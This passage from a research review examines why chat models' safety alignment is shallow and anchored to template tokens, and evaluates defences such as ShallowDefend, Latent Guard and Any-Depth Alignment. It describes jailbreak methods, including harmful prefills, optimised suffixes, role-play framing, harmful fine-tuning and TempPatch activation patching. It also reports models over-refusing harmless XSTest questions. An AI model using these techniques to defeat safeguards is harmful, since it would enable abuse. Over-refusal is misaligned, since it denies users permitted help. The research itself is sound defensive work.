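Qi and colleagues also tried to make the alignment deeper. They wrote training examples using 256 harmful requests. Half the time the reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They mixed in everyday requests with the model's own earlier replies to keep it useful.

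After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat diverged much more from its base model in the later tokens of harmful answers. Attacks on it also succeeded less often in every test below.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request followed by text that an algorithm optimised against refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
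| Worst of many replies under varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Ordinary usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred the new version's replies 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent.

The gains are largest where the test resembles the training examples, and fine-tuning can still easily make the model behave harmfully. Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's training data, so they could only add their examples to a finished chat model, which they consider worse than including the examples from the start. They also tested the method on only one model, from 2023.

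Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage well into a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful, so depth may not be the whole problem either. They propose training models to recover from harmful text at any point in the reply.

### How much of the pattern is about safety

The 2024 comparison used only harmful requests. Chat training also teaches a model tone, layout and how to use a template, all of which could change the start of a reply. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had already found something similar without focusing on safety. It checked how highly the base model ranked each token in chat models' replies. According to Qi and colleagues, who cite the paper, the differences faded as the replies got longer.

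*Nudging* (2024) links such differences to the base model's uncertainty. The base model gave no token a probability above 0.5 at only 11 percent of all positions, but these included over 80 percent of the positions where the chat model's preferred token was outside the base model's top three. A reply can start in many ways, so the base model is likely to be uncertain at the opening.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in a newer model, Llama-3.1 8B. The divergence on HEx-PHI requests fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. They also counted the tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does. This count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from the fifteenth on for harmful requests, and from 30 to 25 for harmless everyday instructions.

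The counts therefore fell by 22 and 17 percent. Harmful requests produced more disagreement between the models at every point, but much of the decline also occurred with harmless requests. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. Bach and colleagues take them as a sign that safety training was incomplete, but these tokens could equally reflect differences in how a chat model formats its replies. The comparison is also imperfect because it paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3.

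*SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The trained models diverged strongly from the base model throughout their replies to safety requests, but only slightly on general requests. Whether divergence is concentrated in the early tokens therefore depends on the training method.

Bach and colleagues raised the divergence to between 6 and 10 by penalising, at every step, the tokens that the base model preferred. This penalty raises the divergence almost by definition, so a high value isn't a measure of safety. Better evidence is that harmful answers fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent in a test where the reply started with four tokens of a non-refusal.

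### An explicit decision before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) proposed in *SHALLOWDEFEND* to use shallow alignment instead of removing it. They argue that if a short span at the start of the output determines the rest, a developer can put an explicit safety decision there. ShallowDefend has a system prompt with instructions to write one line about what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a line with a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply.

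They trained the chat models Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in this format on multi-turn conversations, including some in which the user spreads a harmful request over innocuous-looking messages. In the simplest version, the model got a reward when its decision in the last turn correctly reflected whether the conversation was harmful. The average share of safe replies in five tests rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen3. The system prompt alone, without training, raised it to 66.3 percent for Llama and 71.8 percent for Qwen3. The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording, refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen3.

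Ma and colleagues report that the divergence due to training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades afterwards. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Ma and colleagues compare a chat model before and after the new training, with the same system prompt. Even the model they call "base" is a chat model without that prompt.

This measurement is only weak evidence that the divergence has moved to the decision. All the models scored the same fixed text, the chat model's reply without the system prompt, which contains no assessment or decision line. Ma and colleagues took the position of the decision from other texts, which the models had written themselves. So the peak only matches the token position where a decision usually comes in those other texts.

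Their interventions are more convincing. In 104 held-out final turns, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with a fixed text and let the model write the reply. When this text ended in a decision to refuse, even the untrained models gave only safe replies, much like the base models given a refusal opening. When it ended in a decision to comply, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones. The written decision therefore influences the reply, but the trained models must also be responding to something else, presumably the conversation itself.

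### Where behaviour changed and where the decision was computed

By the time the model produces probabilities for the first reply token, attention has brought in information from the whole prompt. A large divergence between the chat and base models at this token shows that they process the prompt differently, but not at which position or layer the difference arises.

Two chat models with identical output probabilities could detect harmful requests at different tokens. One might do so at the request's last word, with the template tokens only passing the result along, while the other does so only at the blank line before the reply. Both would have the same divergence from a given base model at every token and the same stock refusals, but removing the template, or changing the activations at one of its tokens, could affect them very differently.

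Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that starting a reply with "I" doesn't commit a model to refusing. As a defence, they forced Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to start every reply with "I". On one set of prompts designed to prevent refusal, this cut the share of replies without a refusal from 64 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5. But on the harmless questions in XSTest, refusals rose only from 2 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5 and from 12.0 to 20.8 percent in Gemma 2, and accuracy on a sample of mathematics problems didn't change in either model. Gu and colleagues infer that advanced models compress a complex safety decision into one token, because refusals nearly always start with "I". Output probabilities can't establish this, and these results are evidence against it.

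The same forced token thus led to refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. "I" can begin either "I cannot" or "I'd be happy to". Forcing it makes a refusal easier to start, but whether the model refuses still depends on the request.

Studies of a model's internals need similar care. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behaviour may be modular, because researchers have traced refusal to particular components in some models. It adds that this does not mean safety as a whole is a filter attached to the end of the model.

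A low divergence later in the reply is just as ambiguous. It shows that the chat model would continue a harmful answer much as its base model would, but the chat model may still represent the request as harmful while doing so. The deeper training by Qi and colleagues hints at this, since 256 harmful requests were enough to teach Llama-2 to refuse after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The model may have learned to use an existing signal, though the training could also have created one.

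Under the hypothesis of template-anchored safety alignment, a model's decision whether to refuse relies too heavily on information gathered at the post-instruction tokens. Any-Depth Alignment is a defence that reinserts template tokens in the middle of a reply. Both depend on what the model computes at those tokens. Two models can differ in that computation and still give the same first word, so only the activations can settle questions about it.

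## Hidden states at the end of the request and at the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refuse less often without their post-instruction tokens. They then compared the models' hidden states (here, the residual stream vectors) just before those tokens and at the last of them. They conclude that a model represents the harmfulness of a request mainly at the end of the request, and refusal mainly at the end of the template.

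They compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last post-instruction token (positions −6 and −1 in Llama 3). Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the hidden state at the end of the request is the same with or without the post-instruction tokens, even if Llama 3 refuses the request in one case and answers it in the other.

### The cluster score

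Zhao and colleagues sorted requests into four groups according to whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Two groups contain the intended behaviour, namely harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. At every layer, and at each of the two positions, they averaged the hidden states of these two groups to get two centres. They then scored other hidden states by comparing them with both:

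$$s^{(l)}(h) = \cos\!\left(h,\ \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(h,\ \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

A positive score means the hidden state is closer in angle to the refused-harmful centre, and a negative score means it is closer to the accepted-harmless one. Suppose the centres are (4, 3) and (3, 4). A hidden state of (2, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second, so its score is 0.2 and it is closer to the refused-harmful centre.

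For requests that the model handled as intended, this score can't show whether the position represents harmfulness or refusal, because the two centres differ in both. The other two groups, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, are more informative because each request matches one centre in harmfulness and the other in refusal.

| Request | Nearer centre if the position represents harmfulness | Nearer centre if it represents refusal |
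|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading financial options. Harmful requests that the models accepted were harder to find, because the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues added SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request.

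At the end of the request, the misbehaving cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, in all three models and across all layers. At the end of the template, they grouped by refusal. Grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 is less capable and needs more layers to decide. They didn't test this, and Llama 2's template, unlike the other two, has no assistant header.

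They also scored the two tokens before the end of the request and every token in the template region, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last request token was the only position where both kinds of misbehaving case grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

### Other explanations for the grouping

The two positions may not have been compared on the same harmful requests. According to the paper's appendix, accepted harmful requests were easier to find for the first position, because the models refuse less without the post-instruction tokens. This suggests that some of those accepted requests were AdvBench requests that the models would refuse inside the full template. Such requests would resemble the refused-harmful centre, which came partly from AdvBench.

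A further analysis of Llama 2 largely avoids this problem by scoring each request at both positions and averaging each position's scores over all layers. Zhao and colleagues call these averages the model's beliefs of harmfulness and refusal, though the averages only measure which centre the hidden states are closer to. Harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had low harmfulness scores. Many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive harmfulness scores, but others did not, so some acceptances may come from a failure to represent the request as harmful.

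The last word or punctuation mark of a request may also affect the hidden state there. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to end without a full stop and harmless ones with one, the difference between their average hidden states will partly reflect punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar problem with a direction taken at the last request token. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained how far prompts lay along the direction, so the paper didn't use it as a comparison for the refusal direction. But among prompts with the same last token, models trained on the same data still agreed fairly well (an average correlation of 0.74), so the direction didn't only reflect how requests end.

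This problem could also affect the clusters at the end of the request. The refused harmless requests and some of the accepted harmless ones came from XSTest, so the two groups share a style as well as being harmless. The problem is smaller at the end of the template, where the token is the same in every prompt.

Zhao and colleagues raise another objection in their online summary. The grouping at the end of the template might still reflect harmfulness as the model represents it, which could be wrong. The model would then accept a harmful request because, by that point, it had come to represent the request as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to interventions.

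### The harmfulness direction

They extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, using the difference-in-means method that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. They extracted the refusal direction at the last post-instruction token, using refused and accepted requests.

Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94 percent of them, while the refusal direction reached 100 percent at layer 11. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use harmfulness to decide whether to refuse, but that it isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

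The directions are quite different, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the hidden states of refused requests have an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests average −0.14.

However, a low similarity doesn't prove that the directions represent different concepts. Attention can change the direction that encodes a piece of information when copying it between positions, so a model could represent the same concept along different directions at −6 and −1. The steering results above don't settle the question either, because both directions cause refusal. Distinguishing the two concepts requires a task in which more harmfulness should make the model say yes.

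### The reply-inversion experiment

Zhao and colleagues built such a task by asking the model about a request instead of asking it to carry the request out. One of their examples is a harmless question about how to kill the lights in a room. The experiment has four steps:

1. Put the request into a sentence about what the user wants, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
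2. Run the model without intervention. It should answer "No", because switching off the lights is harmless.
3. Add the harmfulness direction to the tokens before the question. The model starts to answer "Certainly".
4. Add the refusal direction instead. The model generally still answers "No".

In an ordinary conversation, both directions make a refusal more likely, one by making the request seem more harmful and the other by strengthening the refusal signal. The question about harm separates these effects. If the model represents the request about the lights as more harmful, the correct answer becomes "Certainly", whereas a signal that promotes words of refusal favours "No".

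An unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, since an intervention with no effect would leave the same answer. Cases where the refusal direction changes the answer are more informative, because the change is the opposite of what a direction representing harmfulness should produce. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tends to produce "Certainly", although a model that represented the request as even less harmful should keep answering "No". In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a dangerous request changes "Certainly" to "No".

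Subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" for harmful requests, as if they were harmless, while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The main results are for Qwen2, but the pattern was similar for Llama 3 and for other wordings of the question. Zhao and colleagues plot the main results as curves without giving rates in the text, but they give rates for a version of the test on a single category of harm, described below.

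The paper calls the share of "No" answers in this task the "refusal rate". A reader of the online post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, and that if the refusal direction only produced this answer, it had failed to cause a real refusal. One of the authors replied that the name describes what the direction does, which may be to promote words with a negative meaning that depends on the context. The author expected that without the two fixed answers, the model would sometimes decline to reply and sometimes answer something like "No".

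The reader's objection makes the refusal direction harder to interpret. A direction that promotes "No" in answer to a factual question might partly represent negation, and could lead to refusal because refusals start with negative phrases. The objection doesn't affect the evidence for the harmfulness direction, because that direction changed the answer about harm.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the two interventions at different positions. They added the harmfulness direction only before the question, so that it would affect the request and not the question about it. In Qwen2, the refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including those in the template. The weak effect before the question fits their view that refusal forms at the post-instruction tokens, but it would also be expected if a direction works best near the kind of token it came from,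 whatever it represents. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, they also took directions between harmful and harmless requests from several positions and tested them by adding them before the question. The direction from the last request token changed the answer most, which is compatible with both explanations.

### Directions for different kinds of harm

The harmfulness direction is an average over many kinds of harmful request, and the directions for individual kinds differ considerably. Zhao and colleagues extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

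They then repeated the reply-inversion test on harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting different harmfulness directions. These are the highest rates across layers.

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Share of "No" answers in Qwen2 |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

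So a direction from the wrong category could fail to change the answer in about two thirds of cases, and even the average direction failed in nearly half. Qwen2 evidently represents some kinds of harm similarly, but no single harmfulness direction works equally well for all of them. Differences between categories also appeared in Llama 3 and, less strongly, in Llama 2.

Some of the contrast with refusal may come from reading the hidden states at different positions. Requests about violence and requests about elections will often end in different words, while the last template token is always the same. However, different endings don't easily explain why the directions from violence and adult content worked equally well on the same requests.

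### Latent Guard and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers at the last request token and classifies the request as harmful if the average is positive. The centres come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and the detector works without a separate model.

Latent Guard did well on some requests that had bypassed refusal. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 percent of harmful requests rewritten with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, Meta's content classifier. But it correctly classified only 53.5 percent of requests inside misleading role-play and similar framings, compared with 91.4 percent for Llama Guard 3. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 version detected 34.0 percent of unsafe messages and Llama Guard 3 detected 47.2 percent.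 Latent Guard's accuracy on another collection rose sharply when the researchers added a few dozen examples of the relevant kind of harm, which fits the differences between categories.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant replies. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but here too their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

A related result suggests that the last template token may represent more than refusal. After the fine-tuning, the average hidden state of accepted harmless requests was subtracted from that of harmful requests that the model now also accepted. Adding the difference to the hidden states of harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal. Since the model accepted both groups, their hidden states should barely have differed if this position represented only the model's behaviour. Either some information about harmfulness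 remained there, or the model still produced a refusal signal that no longer controlled the reply.

### Models, labels and prompts

Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and say that models may represent harmfulness and refusal in other ways or mix the two. The three models they studied have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they warn that the findings may not extend to larger ones. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1 8B, it finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers.

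The labels "accepted" and "refused" depend on stock phrases. Labeling errors matter more here than in an overall refusal rate, because the cluster analysis relies on the misbehaving cases, and a few wrong labels could noticeably change a small group's average.

The threshold of zero is also a choice. Zhao and colleagues note that the clusters probably overlap and that the best threshold may not be zero. The choice directly affects Latent Guard, which flags requests based on the threshold. It matters less for the comparison of positions, because moving the threshold wouldn't change which group scores higher on average. Accepted harmful requests score higher than refused harmless ones at the end of the request and lower at the end of the template.

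All the clustering and steering experiments used English requests in the models' default templates. Wang and colleagues report that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in other languages, so cluster centres computed from English requests may classify translated requests poorly. A raw completion has no post-instruction token at which to measure refusal. One could still measure harmfulness at the last request token, after checking that the centres work for that format.

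## Interventions on the template region

Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every token, so their results can't show which tokens matter. Zhao and colleagues compared token positions, but mostly by measuring hidden states. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025), Leong, Yin and colleagues changed activations only at the post-instruction tokens. This tested their hypothesis of template-anchored safety alignment, which is that whether a chat model refuses depends too heavily on those tokens.

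The experiments used six chat models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request from JailbreakBench with a harmless one from Alpaca that had the same number of tokens. Because the lengths match, each template token has the same position in both prompts, which makes it easy to copy activations from one prompt into the other.

### Attention from the last template token

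A layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the positions it can read. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from those positions.

For every head, Leong and colleagues added up the weight that the last template token gives to the request and the weight that it gives to the template. They averaged these sums over the prompts and compared harmful with harmless ones:

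$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\alpha_R$ is a head's average total weight on region $R$. If a head's weight on the template averages 0.20 for harmless prompts and 0.42 for harmful ones, its shift toward the template is 0.22.

Across the six models, the attention heads with large shifts mostly moved from the request toward the template when the request was harmful. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama-3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

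The averages are less uniform. In Llama-3 8B, the request lost 0.05 of the attention weight and the template gained 0.045. In Llama-2 7B, the request lost 0.178 but the template gained only 0.025, and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the prompt. Heads often attend to the first token when no other token is useful, and Leong and colleagues treat this as a special case of their hypothesis. But it is weak support, because most of the weight the request lost in Llama-2 did not go to the template.

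Attention weights show how much a head attends to a position, but not what information it takes from there or whether that information affects the reply.

### Replacing the values that the last token reads

To test for an effect, Leong and colleagues ran a harmful request through the model and replaced some of the values that the last template token reads with values from the paired harmless request. They replaced the values at either the request's tokens or the template tokens, and left the last template token's own values unchanged.

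They measured the effect with a linear probe, a direction along which one can read off a property of a hidden state. The probe was the difference in means between harmless and harmful prompts at the last token and last layer. It distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average accuracy of 98.7 percent. If $m$ is the reading along this direction, the normalised effect of replacing the values in region $R$ is

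$$\frac{m(\text{harmful, with harmless values in } R) - m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless}) - m(\text{harmful})}$$

An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model's final state looks like its state for a harmless request. If the reading is −4 for a harmful request, 6 for a harmless one and 3 after the replacement, the effect is 7/10, or 0.7.

Leong and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and replaced values in more and more of them. At the template tokens, replacing values in just a few heads had a large effect. The effect at the request's tokens stayed much smaller, and in most models the gap remained wide as the number of heads grew.

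So the last template token gets most of its information about harmfulness from the other template tokens, and little directly from the request. But those other tokens must have got this information from the request earlier, and they still hold it when the experimenters replace the request's values at this late stage. The result is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' view that the model represents harmfulness at the end of the request and forms refusal at the template.

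It is also unclear whether the probe represents harmfulness or refusal, because its two groups of requests differ in both. Leong and colleagues call the reading a compliance metric, but only the model's replies can confirm that it measures compliance.

A template token may not be necessary for this role. In a case study, Leong and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B one harmful and one harmless request that both ended in a quotation mark, then copied hidden states from the harmful prompt into the harmless one. Copying the state at the quotation mark had a large effect in the middle layers, much like copying the states at the template tokens. They suggest that models tend to collect information at tokens with little meaning of their own. They tested only this pair of prompts, and both still included the template. If the effect is general, a full stop at the end of a raw completion could partly fill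 the same role as the template tokens.

### Replacing template values during the reply

Leong and colleagues then had the models write full replies to harmful requests from HarmBench. They left the requests unchanged but, as each model wrote, replaced the template values in some of its attention heads with those from a harmless prompt. They called this method TempPatch and applied it to 10 to 90 percent of the heads, choosing the percentage for each model on the JailbreakBench requests.

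Three attacks that change only the text of the prompt served as comparisons: a fixed role-play framing, an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrites the request, and a string of optimised text added after the request. TempPatch made the models comply about as often as these attacks, and in some cases more often. The difference was largest in Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.2 3B, which had resisted the other attacks best. The "attack success rate" here is the share of requests with which a classifier judged the model to comply, so it is closer to a compliance rate. TempPatch requires access to the model's internals, so users of a hosted model can't apply it.

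This intervention is much stronger evidence than the probe reading because it changed the models' behaviour. It shows that false information at the template tokens can override an unaltered harmful request. It doesn't show that a model needs the template to refuse, since Llama 3 still refused most harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues removed its post-instruction tokens. Removing the tokens leaves the model to rely on the request, with no harmless template values to contradict it.

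The replacement also changes more than safety information. In one published example, Llama-3 8B began its reply to a harmful request with "A simple math problem!" and then answered the request. Leong and colleagues think that information about the harmless instruction had leaked into the reply. The model may therefore start as if it were answering the harmless instruction, then move to the topic it can still read in the harmful request. Qi and colleagues found that chat models tend to continue a harmful answer once one has begun, which would explain why Llama-3 didn't stop. Template values from a different harmful request would be a useful control, since they would change the topic without removing the harmfulness.

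### Attacks and the harmfulness signal

Text-based attacks seem to disturb the same region. Leong and colleagues fitted a probe for harmfulness at each layer and template position of Llama-3 8B, with the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages as the threshold. They counted how often the probes classified the hidden states of attack prompts as harmful.

Successful attacks had a lower count at every template position than plain harmful requests. When an attack failed, the count at the last few template positions started low but rose steeply in the middle layers, to about the usual level for harmful requests. On this account, an attack works if it stops the harmfulness signal from building up at the template, even though the harmful request is still in the prompt.

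These are correlations, so the attack might reduce both the signal and refusal in some other way. The measurements start at the template, so they don't show whether the signal was already weak in the request. Latent Guard, which reads the end of the request, detected most of the persuasively framed requests in Qwen2 but only about half of those with misleading role-play. Probably some attacks hide the harm from the model and others prevent the template tokens from picking it up.

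### Steering toward refusal during the reply

If a model checks for harm only at the template, an attack only has to succeed once. Leong and colleagues therefore tried to make the check available throughout the reply, which they describe as detaching the safety mechanism from the template.

They first applied the template probes to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. In Llama-3 8B, probes from the middle layers could still tell the two apart with fairly high accuracy. They then used the best probe as both a detector and a steering direction. At each reply token, if the hidden state's reading along the probe exceeded a threshold, they added a multiple of the probe to the hidden state:

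$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d \quad \text{if } x^{\top} d > \lambda$$

Here $d$ is the harmfulness probe from the template, $\lambda$ is the midpoint between the average readings for harmful and harmless replies, and $\alpha$ was 1 for Llama-3 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B.

| Model | Attack | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Role-play framing | 89.3% | 0.0% |
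| Gemma 2 9B | Optimised text | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Repeated rewriting | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | Role-play framing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | Optimised text | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | Repeated rewriting | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These large reductions are weak evidence about whether refusal was anchored to the template, because a good detector that triggers refusal should reduce successful attacks however the model normally decides whether to refuse. The comparison also covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the steering would interrupt harmless replies.

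Leong and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and point out that it doesn't change the model's weights, so any learned shortcut remains. They don't claim that every chat model depends on the template to this degree. They suggest that some training methods, including training a model to refuse partway through a reply, may reduce the problem.

### Assistant headers in the middle of a reply

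Another way to repeat the check is to repeat the template tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted another assistant header partway through a model's reply. The model then often refused a request it had been answering.

To get harmful replies long enough to test this at different depths, they fine-tuned a GPT model until it answered every harmful request in four collections, with replies averaging over 3,500 tokens. They then started other models' replies with the opening of one of these answers, from a few dozen tokens up to 2,500. With 25 such tokens, refusal on AdvBench fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent in ordinary chat models. Refusal fell more slowly in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, but was below 25 percent after 100 tokens.

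The defence has two versions. In the first, called rethinking, software copies the unfinished reply at regular intervals, adds the header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. In the second, a linear probe reads a hidden state at the inserted header, and the software stops the reply if the probe classifies it as harmful. The model doesn't have to write extra tokens for this version, but the operator needs access to the model's hidden states.

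These are the refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B when its reply started with 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through a reply | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Header, then a short continuation | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
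| Header, then a linear probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The second row is the method of Qi and colleagues, whose training examples had at most 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal. The method helps at 500 tokens, but much less than the header does. In Claude Sonnet 4, the header with a short continuation restored refusal to over 95 percent at the same depth.

The probe stayed near 100 percent at all depths in the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They also tested two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Asking a reasoning model to judge its own reply worked poorly, because these models need to write a lot before they give a good answer. In the DeepSeek model, the header was also less effective at producing written refusals, but the probe still detected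 nearly all the harmful replies.

The probe rarely flagged harmless text. It flagged at most 1.8 percent of Gemma 2 9B's replies in any of the seven collections of benchmark questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics and programming, and 0.4 percent on XSTest.

### Headers compared with ordinary tokens

Zhang and colleagues call the header tokens "Safety Tokens" because the harmfulness signal is much easier to read there than in the reply. They took 30,000 training conversations and cut each reply to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they recorded the hidden states of the last token the model had written and of a token in an inserted header. Probes on the header token were over 99.5 percent accurate across model families and consistently outperformed probes on the last written token.

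This comparison favours the header partly because a header token is always the same, while the last written token can be any word. An inserted newline is a better control because it is also always the same. In Llama-3.1 8B, the signal from a newline was clearer than that from the last written token but less clear than that from any header token. The word "assistant" without the special tokens around it gave one of the clearest signals.

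The header therefore does more than provide a fixed place to read from. Safety training may explain the difference, since chat models have learned to decide at this point whether to answer or refuse. Another possible explanation is that the word "assistant" signals a new reply, which calls for a summary of the conversation so far, whereas a newline is also common inside replies, where the model mainly has to predict the next line of the same text. A base model that had never learned to refuse would be a useful comparison, because if a header helped as much there, safety training wouldn't explain the difference.

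The source of the training text is a more serious problem. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful replies came from the fine-tuned GPT model and the harmless ones from two public collections of conversations, so a probe could partly learn to recognise the GPT model's style. The tests with long harmful openings used text from the same model, so recognising its style would raise a probe's score on them too.

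Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked on text that the target models had written themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran four kinds of attack prompt against Gemma 2 9B, and the probe lowered the attacks' average success rate from over 50 percent to 2 percent. But it checked the reply every 25 tokens, and one positive result counted as a successful defence. The figures therefore show that the system catches harmful replies, but they don't measure the accuracy of a single reading.

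### Whether the header stores a decision

The model has learned to collect certain information at header tokens, and this tendency persists from one header to the next. An inserted header cannot have stored anything earlier, because it wasn't in the text before. Zhang and colleagues write that their method "unlocks" an assessment that the model already has, which could wrongly suggest that a later header retrieves a safety decision stored in the header tokens before the reply.

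That leaves two possibilities. The header could retrieve an assessment that the model made at earlier tokens, or it could lead the model to make a new one. Zhang and colleagues' measurements at different depths favour a new assessment. Right after the prompt, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped in the header's hidden states, and they separated more clearly as the reply got longer. A stored decision would not become clearer as the model wrote more harmful text. (The published picture reduces each hidden state to two numbers, so some of the overlap may come from the reduction.)

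Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence in Gemma 2 by following several internal features associated with refusal through one harmful reply. The features were almost inactive while the harmful text continued, and became active at the inserted header. This reply therefore shows no sign of an unexpressed refusal while the model was producing the harmful text. The evidence is limited to one prompt, and the tool for extracting the features came from the base version of Gemma 2.

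The model can also assess its reply without the new header that Zhang and colleagues insert. In Gemma 2, asking in plain words whether the reply was harmful worked slightly better than inserting the header with a short continuation. Evidently, any later text that prompts for this information can elicit it, although the question also prompts the model to look for harm in a way the header doesn't.

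A model can contain a readable harmfulness signal and still not refuse. In the DeepSeek model, the probe found the signal even when the header failed to produce a refusal. Fine-tuning also weakened refusal more than it weakened the signal. After Gemma 2 was trained on harmless instructions for 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped over 99 percent of replies that started with 100 harmful tokens. In the version of Gemma 2 that had learned to refuse partway through a reply, the refusal rate at this depth fell from 90 to 10 percent within about 50 steps of the same training. Even after Gemma 2 was trained on harmful replies, the probe still stopped about 90 percent.

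The best explanation is that a header prompts the model to assess the conversation and puts it at a point where refusing is a likely next step. Whether the model refuses then depends on how the rest of it uses that assessment. This would also explain why the method works better in models with stronger safety training.

Later layers can block refusal even when earlier ones have computed it. In one study, steering Llama-3.1 8B toward a compliant persona reduced its refusal rate from 97 to 2 percent. Removing the persona direction in a group of late layers returned refusal to its normal level, while removing a random direction did not. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers partly restored refusal, but adding it in early layers did not, as expected if the persona acts between them. A strong refusal signal at a template token in a middle layer may therefore not affect the reply.

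### Models that read in both directions

All the models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning that they generate text one token at a time and process each token without access to later text. Among the template tokens, only the closing ones follow the request and can hold information about it, so it is hard to tell whether they matter because of their meaning or because they come last.

Unlike autoregressive models, masked diffusion models start with a reply made of blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, every token can attend to the whole text in both directions, so the template tokens before the request can hold as much information about it as those after it.

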